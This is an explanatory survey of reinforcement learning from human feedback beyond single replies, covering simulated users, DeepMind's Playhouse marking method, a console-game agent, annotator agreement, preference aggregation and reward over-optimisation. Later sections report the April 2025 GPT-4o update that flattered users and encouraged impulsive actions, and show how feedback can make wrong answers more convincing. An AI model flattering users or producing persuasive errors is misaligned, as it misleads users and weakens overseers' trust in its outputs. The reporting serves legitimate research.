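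The researchers tested the method on a teacher model that had to explain a topic to a student model without knowing how the student preferred to learn. With models of 3 billion parameters, a judge preferred ordinary RLHF on whole conversations to RLHF on single replies 82 per cent of the time. It preferred a variant of the new method to RLHF on whole conversations 86 per cent of the time. With 770 million parameters, RLHF on whole conversations was preferred to RLHF on single replies only 55 per cent of the time. The judge for the single-reply training had been told to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation, but it had no access to the turns that would follow.

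Both speakers in these conversations were models trained on dialogues written by Google's Gemini, which also judged the results. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about training algorithms but little about how people would respond to the teacher.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) reports that single-turn methods extended to dialogue got worse as conversations continued, while a method that trained on conversations with the current policy improved. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes several ways to adapt direct preference optimisation to whole conversations.

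Wu and colleagues score each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation several times and averaging the scores of the results. The score rewards success at the task and an engaging conversation, and deducts for text that the user has to read and write. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with a goal that the assistant cannot see. Because the user is also a language model, the program can return to the same point and try another reply. Dialogue can therefore be reset as easily as single answers could, as long as the simulated user reacts roughly as people do.

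Wu and colleagues then tested the model with 201 people, who each wrote a document with an assistant over at least eight turns. Users of the trained model reported 17.6 per cent higher satisfaction and spent 10.4 per cent less time than users of the original, Llama-3.1-8B, though some complained that it asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, against 16 per cent for the original, but it answered only 72 per cent of clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent. The training used no human judgements, so the study tests the simulated user more than human feedback.

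### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones. They took 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an assistant changes flight bookings or handles returns while a language model plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer with the same assistant and compared these people with 31 simulators.

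The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They were more polite than people and varied less, gave all their details at the start and seldom seemed unsure what they wanted. When the assistant made a mistake, they tried something else without objecting, as a person would have done. The assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulated users also gave inflated ratings, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18 per cent of the scale.

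The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index that combines behaviour, task success and ratings, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The human customers were also acting out written instructions, so people with their own money at stake might differ from the simulators even more.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares conversations with simulated users to about a thousand real conversations in 16 fields. The simulated users missed some kinds of field-specific behaviour. According to the paper, judging conversations one by one can hide such differences, because each simulated conversation may look natural even though together they lack the variety of real ones. Annotators missed Sparrow's biases for the same reason.

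### What an unrealistic user does to the policy

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters for training. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had typed in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Language models supplied the rewards in every case.

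Next, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They chose the assistant trained with the role-playing user over the untrained one 51 per cent of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user over the untrained one 58 per cent of the time, and over the one trained with the role-playing user 57 per cent of the time.

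The role-play training had looked successful while it was running. When the assistants talked to the role-playing user, judges gave 88.5 out of 100 to the assistant trained with that user and 88.7 to the one trained with the fine-tuned user. When they talked to the fine-tuned user, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5. A developer who tested the first assistant only with the role-playing user would have seen a gain of 20 points over the untrained model, but people would hardly have noticed an improvement.

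In a comparison with another role-play version, the gap also widened as conversations with the fine-tuned user went on. Suh and colleagues liken this to compounding errors in imitation learning, because an assistant trained only with cooperative users handles awkward follow-ups badly.

More realistic role-play helped somewhat. On WildBench, a test based on real requests, the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user beat the untrained one 55 per cent of the time. The win rate rose to 60 per cent when each conversation opened with a real person's message, and to 61 per cent when the simulator was also given a personality, such as an impatient one. Training with the fine-tuned user raised it to 68 per cent, and a larger fine-tuned simulator raised it to 75 per cent, but larger role-playing simulators did not improve it significantly. The choice of simulated user made no clear difference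 in mathematics or coding, where a right answer depends less on how the conversation goes.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose role-playing user produced an assistant that people liked better. The two projects used different assistants and rewards, and Wu and colleagues told their simulator to match the style of the user's earlier messages. They also rewarded the assistant directly for reaching the user's hidden goal and saving the user's time, so even an over-cooperative user may have taught it to ask useful questions. Suh and colleagues' study with people tested only the simplest role-playing user. A role-playing user can work, but a developer can only tell whether it has by testing the assistant on people or on a different simulator.

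A simulator trained on real users' words may still be unrealistic in some settings. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat, scored 62.0, below many models that were only told to play a customer. People chatting about whatever they like behave differently from customers who want to change a booking.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, train simulators with reinforcement learning. Their model, DITTO, writes a response, receives a written critique from another language model, writes a second response using the critique, and learns from the scores of both. After training, it needs no critique. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 on one test of simulating users, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.4. The same training without critiques reached 0.86, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement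 learning itself. These scores measure how closely the simulator resembles people, and Suh and colleagues' experiment suggests also checking what an assistant learns from the simulator.

Suh and colleagues' results bear on premise 3, that the policy needs the real environment or a faithful simulator. Their best simulator, built from a fixed record of old conversations, was far from a perfect copy of a person, but it was good enough to improve the assistant for people it had never interacted with.

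That simulator is also an imitation policy, trained by behavioural cloning on the user's side of the conversation, so its training data has limited coverage too. The data records people's reactions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As a new assistant changes during training, it may write replies unlike any those people saw, and the simulator then has to extrapolate their reactions. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with a second simulator, fine-tuned on conversations from a different period with different models. The assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8, and the best of those trained with role-playing users scored 76.8. To limit the drift in longer training, they suggest branching short simulated exchanges from real conversations and retraining the simulator as the assistant changes.

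## Embodied agents: feedback fine-tuning in a simulated world

Like a dialogue system, a robot that carries out spoken requests depends on another speaker, but it also depends on a physical world. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team built such a robot in the simulated Playhouse by cloning human players. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team then trained the clone on people's judgements. The simulator provided the walls, shelves and toys, but the team also needed someone to give the robot instructions throughout its training.

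The demonstrations came from pairs of people. For five minutes, a setter gave instructions or asked questions, and a solver responded. The simulator arranged the rooms and objects differently in each episode. The team then trained an agent to imitate the solvers. The summary of *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives the agent's success rate as 75 per cent relative to human solvers, which is a little over 70 per cent in absolute terms.

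Players in these recordings were idle 69 per cent of the time on average. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) points out that the cloning loss gives an idle step the same weight as a grasp, although the grasp may decide whether the robot succeeds. Human judgements can give decisive steps more weight.

### Marking moments instead of comparing episodes

The team had human setters play with the cloned policy to collect behaviour for people to judge. In some episodes a second person watched, took control when the robot was failing, and handed control back after completing the task. These episodes contained many mistakes followed by corrections.

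Two Playhouse episodes have different rooms, conversations and requests, unlike two summaries of the same article. The robot might put yellow fruit in a row in one episode and say what colour a chest is in the other. A rater choosing between them might favour the robot with the easier request. The team had also decided against staging the same interaction twice.

Raters therefore looked at one episode at a time. They moved back and forth through a video recorded from the solver's viewpoint and marked the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, they were to give positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. They were to give negative marks for picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking over other objects.

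The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had one rater, and some showed two people playing together. At five minutes each, the episodes add up to about three and a half years of play, which is more than the demonstrations used for cloning.

Each mark is still a comparison, but between a later moment and an earlier one in the same episode. Both moments usually share the same room and request, so an agent that plays badly cannot be rated well just because it started in a lucky position.

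### From marks to rewards

The team calls its reward model "inter-temporal Bradley-Terry" because it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to moments at different times. Let x_t be everything the solver has seen and heard up to step t, and let U(x_t) be a network's estimate of how well the episode is going. For two moments t₁ < t₂, the loss depends on the marks between them.

| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss |
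|---|---|
| Only positive | −log σ( U(x_t₂) − U(x_t₁) ) |
| Only negative | −log σ( U(x_t₁) − U(x_t₂) ) |
| None | C ( U(x_t₂) − U(x_t₁) )² |
| Both kinds | The pair is left out |

Training therefore makes U rise across stretches with positive marks, fall across stretches with negative ones, and stay level where raters marked nothing. The constant C sets how strongly training keeps U level.

During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward at each step is the change in U:

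r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

Suppose a setter asks the robot to put a tissue roll in the bath. U might be 0 at the start, 1.0 when the robot holds the roll, 0.3 after it drops the roll and 2.0 when the roll is in the bath. The rewards are 1.0, −0.7 and 1.7, which add up to 2.0, the final value minus the initial one. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll gains nothing as long as U falls back each time. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step. A reward 17 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

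The reward model had the same architecture as the policy and started from the cloned policy's parameters. The team also made its own examples of bad behaviour by replacing the setter's instruction, or something the solver had said, with one from another episode, so that the behaviour no longer fitted the request. It did this for about a third of the episodes. The team also tried a model that predicted the raters' marks directly at each step. Policies trained with it did better than the clone but clearly worse than those trained with U.

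The team gives every mark equal weight, and raters tend to notice what is happening at that moment. This can make a policy short-sighted. Suppose the duck is behind a box, and raters have usually given negative marks when the robot moved objects without being asked. The policy may then be less likely to move the box, even though that is the only way to reach the duck. Judgements of longer interactions would help, but they would provide fewer rewards to learn from.

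### Replaying the setter

Existing reinforcement learning algorithms needed too much practice, and were too unstable, to train the policy through live interaction with people. The team considered training on a large fixed record instead, but mainly used a method it calls setter-replay. The program picks a recorded episode, recreates its starting arrangement of rooms and objects, and replays the setter's words and movements. The policy controls the solver and can act differently from the recording. The simulator computes the consequences of the solver's actions, but the setter still behaves exactly as it did in the recording.

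A replayed setter cannot answer a clarifying question. If the instruction is "Put the ball in the box" and the room contains a white ball and a red one, asking which ball is meant earns a positive mark under the rating guidelines. The policy can therefore be rewarded for asking, but the recording is unlikely to contain an answer unless the original solver asked the same question. Like InstructGPT in its one-step environment, the policy gets no practice at using the reply.

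The replayed setter's timing can also be wrong. In the original episode, the setter timed each instruction by watching the solver. A policy slower than that solver may be given the next instruction before it has finished, and a faster one may have to wait. The policy also practises only on requests that somebody has already made, although the number of recordings makes this less restrictive.

Throughout reinforcement learning, the team continued to train the policy on the original human demonstrations, which made up half of each batch. The other half came from replayed episodes. The team found that only the decision about when to speak needed a KL penalty. Continued training on the demonstrations probably did much to keep the rest of the policy's behaviour close to what people do.

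### Results in the Playhouse

In live five-minute sessions, the policy trained with feedback succeeded 89 per cent of the time, which the paper gives as both 92 and 93 per cent of the human rate. It also finished tasks faster than the clone. Live scores may understate the improvement, because people tend to give easier instructions to weaker robots.

Live testing is also slow. The team usually evaluated a policy over about 2,200 episodes, or more than 180 hours of play. It therefore developed the Standardised Test Suite, which replays a recorded episode up to a chosen point, such as just after an instruction, and then lets the policy continue. Raters watch the result and mark success or failure. This takes less than a sixth of the human time that live testing does. For the feedback study, the team chose 162 scenarios from episodes in which setters had tried to challenge the robot, and ran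 each policy ten times per scenario. The policy trained with feedback did significantly better than the clone.

The fine-tuned agent, with 71 million parameters, also beat a clone with 165 million. On a scripted test called Position, in which the robot must put one named object next to another, the clone stopped improving after about 700,000 updates. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate, so a bigger network or more training on the same demonstrations probably would not have produced the same improvement.

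However, more demonstrations might have helped. In the 2021 study, agents trained on more recorded play were more successful with people, and the policy trained with feedback benefited from several more years of judged play. As with OpenAI's summaries, nobody spent the same amount of human work on new demonstrations and compared the results.

The team also trained policies on programmed rewards for six scripted tasks, including Position, lifting objects and counting. These policies did well on the scripted tasks but badly on the test suite's human instructions, which suggests that success on tasks researchers can program does not carry over to what people ask for. The experiment does not isolate the value of human judgement, though, because these policies practised on computer-generated instructions, while the policies trained on human feedback practised on people's own requests.

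Feedback improved movement much more than speech. Replay may explain part of the difference, but many of the questions, such as whether there is a purple rocket in the room, can be answered without further conversation.

In a final experiment, the team repeated the whole process for one type of request, building a tower. People first asked the cloned policy to build towers in 55,000 episodes. Raters marked these, and the team trained a reward model and a new policy. The team then collected another 66,000 episodes with that policy, retrained the reward model on both sets, and trained a second policy. Each round improved the results, and the second policy scored higher than people did on a test of tower-building scenarios. The second reward model had learned from a better policy's behaviour, but also from more than twice as much data. Without a second set of episodes from the original clone,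 there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

### A setter that can respond

The team also took a first step towards replacing the recording with a model. It cloned the human setters the same way it had cloned the solvers, then trained a solver with this model giving the instructions. The cloned setter did not change during this training, so it was part of the environment, but unlike a recording, it could respond to what the solver did.

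In live sessions, solvers trained with the cloned setter did as well as those trained with replay, but they did significantly worse on the 162 challenging scenarios. The team suspected that the scenarios' difficulty explained the gap, so they repeated the comparison on an older set with easier instructions, and the two kinds of solver did equally well. The cloned setter may have given too few hard instructions, just as simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones.

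DeepMind has since used its Gemini model for this role. *SIMA 2* (2025), by the company's SIMA Team, describes a Gemini-based policy that plays three-dimensional games with a keyboard and mouse. Its training worlds include the Playhouse. In an unfamiliar world, one Gemini model proposes tasks and another model scores the policy's attempts. The policy learns new skills this way without human demonstrations from that world. Because models replace both the setter and the raters, the work tests practice in a simulated world more than it tests human feedback.

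### The language-model recipe in a console game

Many actions need no partner. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the training recipe used for language models to *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox game for two teams of four. Each player starts at one of four points on a small island and runs to one of three jumppads, which throw the player onto the main island. The researchers wanted a policy that always used the jumppad they chose. Good players take about ten seconds to reach a jumppad, and a policy acting at random never reaches one.

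The researchers first trained a policy to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play, a step that corresponds to pretraining a language model. The policy receives only the game's images, as a human player would, and controls the buttons and joysticks. It reached a jumppad in 56 per cent of runs. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 300 selected runs, 100 to each of the three jumppads, all using the character the policy would control. This raised the success rate to 89 per cent but did not train the policy to prefer any one jumppad.

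A policy trained on the 300 runs alone failed about twice as often as one that had first learned from the full record. When the first policy missed a jumppad, it kept running into the wall behind it, while the second could sometimes turn round and try again. The 300 runs contained no such recoveries, so this ability probably came from the full record.

A program supplied all the preferences. It ranked runs that reached the chosen jumppad first, runs that reached another second, and runs that reached none last, and it favoured shorter runs within each group. The study therefore tests the training method without the mistakes and disagreements of human judges. A reward model built on the fine-tuned policy's internal features agreed with the program more than 90 per cent of the time after about 100 comparisons. About 15 runs provide that many comparisons if each run is compared with every other.

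The policy then played 9,600 episodes in the game. After each run τ, the reward model gave it a score r(τ), scaled to lie roughly between 0 and 1, and the update used the loss

L = − r(τ) Σ log π(a_t | recent images)

This algorithm, REINFORCE, has the same form as behavioural cloning, except that the policy imitates its own runs and gives more weight to those with higher scores. Jelley and colleagues trained only the last part of the network and found they did not need a KL penalty.

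Training for the left jumppad worked, although it took about a day of play. Training for the right one reached only about 40 per cent success in the same time. The fine-tuned policy reached the left jumppad from all four starting points, but only 1 per cent of its successful runs to the right jumppad began at the two starting points on the right. So in half of all episodes, it almost never produced the behaviour the reward model was supposed to reinforce. Training worked more evenly when it began from the cloned policy before fine-tuning on the 300 selected runs, because that policy's behaviour was more varied, but it was slower and ended with a lower success rate.

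To solve the problem, the researchers used the reward model to select the best 20 per cent of the runs they had already collected from the policy, and trained the policy to imitate them before starting reinforcement learning. The policy then reached either jumppad in nearly 100 per cent of runs within the same training time.

The uneven starting points also seem to have reduced the accuracy of a weaker reward model, which used random features of the images instead of the policy's features. With more comparisons, its accuracy on the right jumppad fell to about 20 per cent. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it learned to favour runs that began at the bottom left, where 84 per cent of the successful runs to the right jumppad started. Even a perfectly consistent judge can therefore produce an inaccurate reward model if the judge's choices reflect where the runs began.

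### What had to respond

Premise 2, that a policy needs something to respond to its actions, is trivial for text but mattered in both projects. Although both teams had thousands of hours of recorded play, they still ran their policies in the simulator or the game.

Neither study compared this with training on a fixed record, so neither shows that it was the only way to improve the policy. Cloning the best of the policy's earlier runs in *Bleeding Edge* already moved it part of the way towards the chosen jumppad, and needed no further play. Jelley and colleagues leave open how much continuing practice a general policy would need.

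The two studies test different things about premise 3, which requires the real environment or a faithful simulator. The Playhouse robot was trained and tested in the same simulated rooms, so its results, like those of the Atari studies, cannot show how accurate the physics needs to be. But its training partner was a recording that could not react to it, and the policy still performed better with live people after training. Most requests needed nothing further from the setter, and a recording is faithful enough for those. A robot that had to negotiate, or to ask which ball the setter meant, would need a partner that reacts.

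Jelley and colleagues trained their policy in the actual game, so there was no gap between a simulator and the game. The recordings still differed from live play, because they showed all 13 characters, many with altered costumes, while the live policy controlled one character and started with no memory of earlier images. Jelley and colleagues think that differences like these explain why the cloned policy failed so often, and practice in the live game helped it overcome them. The drawback was that the game had to run in real time.

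The Interactive Agents Team expects its framework to work for physical robots. The marking method suits them well because a rater can judge a single recording without anyone repeating the episode. Setter-replay is harder to transfer because, before each practice episode, someone would have to put every object in a real room back where it was when the setter first spoke.

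## What the methods assume about human feedback

Most Playhouse episodes had a single rater, and the reward model was trained on the assumption that anyone else would have made the same marks. The language projects made the same assumption about single annotators' choices. RLHF also assumes that judges can see what matters in an output, and that a reward model fitted to their choices stays accurate as the policy changes. If these assumptions are false, more practice in an environment does not help, because the policy only gets better at earning the wrong rewards.

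### How often judges agree

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries written by their smaller imitation model. Annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. People choosing at random would agree half the time. Researchers agreed about 80 per cent of the time when comparing a human-written summary with one from an imitation model, but only about 65 per cent when both summaries came from the same policy trained with feedback. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95 per cent of the time, so many of the disagreements were probably oversights.

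Agreement rates alone can't separate annotators' mistakes from real differences in taste. Across the training data, annotators agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time, and taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Independent mistakes would produce almost the same figures. If everyone picks the better summary with probability 0.83, two people agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72 of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person 78 per cent of the time. These rates would be the same if 83 per cent of people firmly preferred one summary in each pair and 17 per cent firmly preferred the other.

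Annotators seem to have really differed in their preferences over one pair of summaries in the paper. Someone planning a wedding had written about her anxiety over shopping for a dress. One summary was slightly inaccurate, and the other was accurate but missed the main point. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second.

Ouyang and colleagues found similar agreement on a much wider range of requests. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The researchers also divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of new annotators 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for annotators they had been trained on, so they had learned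 mostly what the annotators had in common.

The test does not show that other people share those preferences. Both groups of annotators came from the same hiring companies. Ouyang and colleagues selected the training annotators partly for their agreement with researchers, and describe them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases. The results show that a team can learn to apply a common standard, much of which the researchers set themselves.

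Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the Reddit project that differed in how much people agreed. The set covering the full range of agreement produced the most accurate model, ahead of the set with the highest agreement. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate one. They explain that people agree most readily when one summary is obviously worse, and the model learns little about finer differences from such pairs.

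The choice of comparisons also changed what the reward model rewarded. Gooding and Mansoor checked its scores against expert ratings of news summaries. Training on high-agreement pairs gave a rank correlation of 0.75 with factual consistency and 0.51 with relevance. Training on pairs from the full range of agreement gave 0.35 and 0.74. Developers who discard disputed comparisons may therefore get a reward model that judges factual consistency better but relevance worse.

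### Pooling people who want different things

The Bradley-Terry model gives each output one score, which can misrepresent a group whose members want different things. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a medical question with a plain answer, an answer with a warning, or a refusal. Of 100 people, 55 rank them in that order, from best to worst. The other 45 like the answer with a warning best, then the refusal, then the plain answer. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores give the following predictions.

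| Comparison | People who choose the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer or warning | 55% | 37% |
| Plain answer or refusal | 55% | 73% |
| Warning or refusal | 100% | 82% |

The answer with the warning gets the highest score, although most people prefer the plain answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when a record leaves out something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing, fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by Borda count. An output's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another output. In this example, the count is 0.725 for the warning, 0.55 for the plain answer and 0.225 for the refusal.

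*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this way of voting favours consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement. A developer with one model for everybody may want that. But the loss function determines the voting rule, and the developer may not realise they are using one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the rule can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, if the 55 people who want the plain answer falsely ranked the warning last, the plain answer would win. The survey says direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because it still fits one implicit reward to everyone's choices.

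*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes two partial remedies. RLHF follows the majority on each pair if only one person judges each comparison, and in other cases reweighting the loss can restore some desirable voting properties. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one judge, but the majority is then that one person's choice, which may not be what most people would choose.

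A single score cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even with reweighting. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. It also describes methods that model several types of annotator, but reports that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the types. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three outputs. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings, but their loss breaks each one into pairs.

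They suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, or giving more weight to some annotators, such as members of a minority group that a text affects. Both approaches require someone to decide whose preferences count, and collecting more comparisons cannot settle that question.

### What judges can see

Annotators can agree with each other and still miss something important. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project, annotators rewarded copied sentences, probably in part because copying was a quick sign of accuracy. Instructions can also have unintended effects. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to reward models for admitting uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect that annotators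 had rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to reward it too.

Annotators were generally told to skip questions they did not know enough to judge. This avoids guesses, but the reward model gets little information about answers that require expertise and has to extrapolate from easier ones.

Feedback can also make a model's wrong answers more convincing while making the model more accurate. Suppose an imitation policy gives correct answers 50 per cent of the time, obviously wrong ones 30 per cent and convincingly wrong ones 20 per cent. Judges cannot tell the convincing errors from correct answers, so the reward model scores both as 1 and obvious errors as 0. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of a high-scoring answer by 7.39 before rescaling.

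| Kind of answer | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 68% |
| Convincingly wrong | 20% | 27% |
| Obviously wrong | 30% | 5% |

The policy is right more often, but 83 per cent of its remaining errors are convincing, up from 40 per cent. This can happen because judges catch some errors and miss others, even if nothing in the training rewards deception.

InstructGPT's annotators caught enough errors to make it more accurate than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from people and models, all but the smallest InstructGPT model gave truthful and informative answers slightly more often than GPT-3. However, this test does not measure whether the remaining errors had become harder to spot.

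Stiennon and colleagues propose training models to help people evaluate outputs. For example, a model that points to the sentence in an article that contradicts a summary would help a judge catch errors that would otherwise take too long to find. The judge still has to check the evidence, since the model can be wrong too.

### Over-optimisation

Even if the judges are reliable, a reward model only estimates what they would choose, and training favors outputs that the model scores highly. Some of these outputs are good and others are overrated. Suppose that quality and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Picking high-scoring outputs then raises quality by half as much as it raises the score, and the rest of the gain is error. The outputs still improve in this case, and they usually get worse only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from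 the outputs that people judged.

To test how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Annotators then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

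The paper includes samples from a policy whose KL divergence from the imitation policy had reached 250. The KL penalty kept the study's main policies much closer to the imitation policy, with divergences of 14 and 18. But divergence is an imperfect guide to quality. When PPO and best-of-n selection reached the same average reward, annotators rated their summaries about equally, although PPO had moved further from the imitation policy.

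The researchers also used best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 summaries to optimise ROUGE, a simpler measure of quality that counts overlapping words. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE agreed with annotators about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from imitation models, but only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on summaries from policies trained with feedback. The reward models still agreed with annotators 62 per cent of the time on these summaries, which people also found hard to compare.

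One reason they held up better may be that they were trained partly on human comparisons of summaries from earlier feedback policies. In 8,665 of those comparisons, both summaries came from the same policy, which had been trained against the earlier reward model. New labels of this kind train the reward model on people's judgements of the outputs it has recently rewarded. Collecting more of the old kind would have helped slowly, since doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

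### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether the old labels can be reused. They explain over-optimisation as a problem of fit. A reward model that can't represent people's judgements exactly is fitted to work best on the imitation policy's answers. A straight line fitted to the left half of a curve will be wrong on the right half, however many points it is fitted to. Similarly, even unlimited comparisons of old answers may leave the reward model wrong about new ones.

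Their solution is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's behaviour. The loss for each pair is multiplied by

w = π(y_w | x) π(y_l | x) / ( π_ref(y_w | x) π_ref(y_l | x) )

where π is the current policy and π_ref is the imitation policy that wrote both answers. If the chosen answer has become three times as likely and the rejected one twice as likely, the pair counts six times as much. With enough data, the reward model then fits the comparisons that people would make between the current policy's answers, although nobody has made them.

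The method needs more data as the policy changes. In the paper's error bound, doubling the largest weight quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee. Retraining the reward model after every update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain it after every 100,000 answers. They then measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original imitation policy, because the corrected reward model should be most accurate there.

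On the Reddit summaries, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6 per cent of the time with three stages of the new method. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller. In these experiments a larger reward model, rather than people, chose the preferred answers for training and judged the results. The method also did better than PPO when GPT-4.1 nano was used for both.

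A further experiment separated the parts of the method, using one training run for each version.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new starting point for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from changing the KL penalty, with no change to the reward model. The importance weighting was also very weak. Large weights make training unstable, so the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that had become a million times as likely therefore counted at most 1.4 per cent more. The results are better evidence for training in stages than for importance weighting.

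Weighting the old comparisons also cannot add information that they lack. If a policy starts inventing quotations and none of the old answers contained an invented quotation, the comparisons don't show how people would judge one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that developers could instead sample new answers and ask people to compare them, but consider this costly and slow. Choosing carefully which answers to label can reduce the cost.

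This strengthens premise 1, that improvement needs judgements of the policy's own behaviour. As the policy changes, people have to judge its new behaviour, so it has to act again between rounds of labelling. A language model can do this by writing more answers, but a robot has to go back into its environment.

### Users' reactions and the GPT-4o rollback

Users of a popular product see its latest behaviour every day, and many react to it without being paid, so their reactions could provide the fresh judgements that a reward model needs. In April 2025, OpenAI gave such reactions a larger role in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

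The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can also favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes involved newer data and the model's memory of users, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI does not report an experiment that separates their effects, so it is unclear how much of the problem the ratings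 caused.

The tests before release had mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user data. That data included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had added to training. If users reward flattery, a test based on their ratings will make a flattering model look like an improvement.

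OpenAI said in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone who gets an encouraging answer about quitting a job may give it a thumbs-up immediately and regret quitting months later. Long-term ratings might capture that regret, but they arrive slowly, and it is hard to tell which of many answers caused it. Even satisfied users may not be well served. Ouyang and colleagues had already warned that the companies deploying a model may want it to hold people's attention longer than is good for them.

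### Models as judges

A language model can also replace the people who compare outputs. This simulated judge differs from a simulated environment because it rates which of two existing answers is better, but does not generate the user's next message or determine where a ball lands.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how well simulated judges work. They built 13 judges from different language models and prompts. For training, they reversed a quarter of the judges' choices at random to imitate people's inconsistency. A thousand comparisons cost $6 with simulated judges and $300 with people. Without the reversals, the judges agreed with the majority vote of three people 65 per cent of the time, about as often as a fourth person did.

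The researchers then compared training methods using simulated and human feedback. The two resulting rankings of eleven systems were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 for the models the team had trained itself. A developer could therefore have used the simulation to choose a method before paying people for comparisons.

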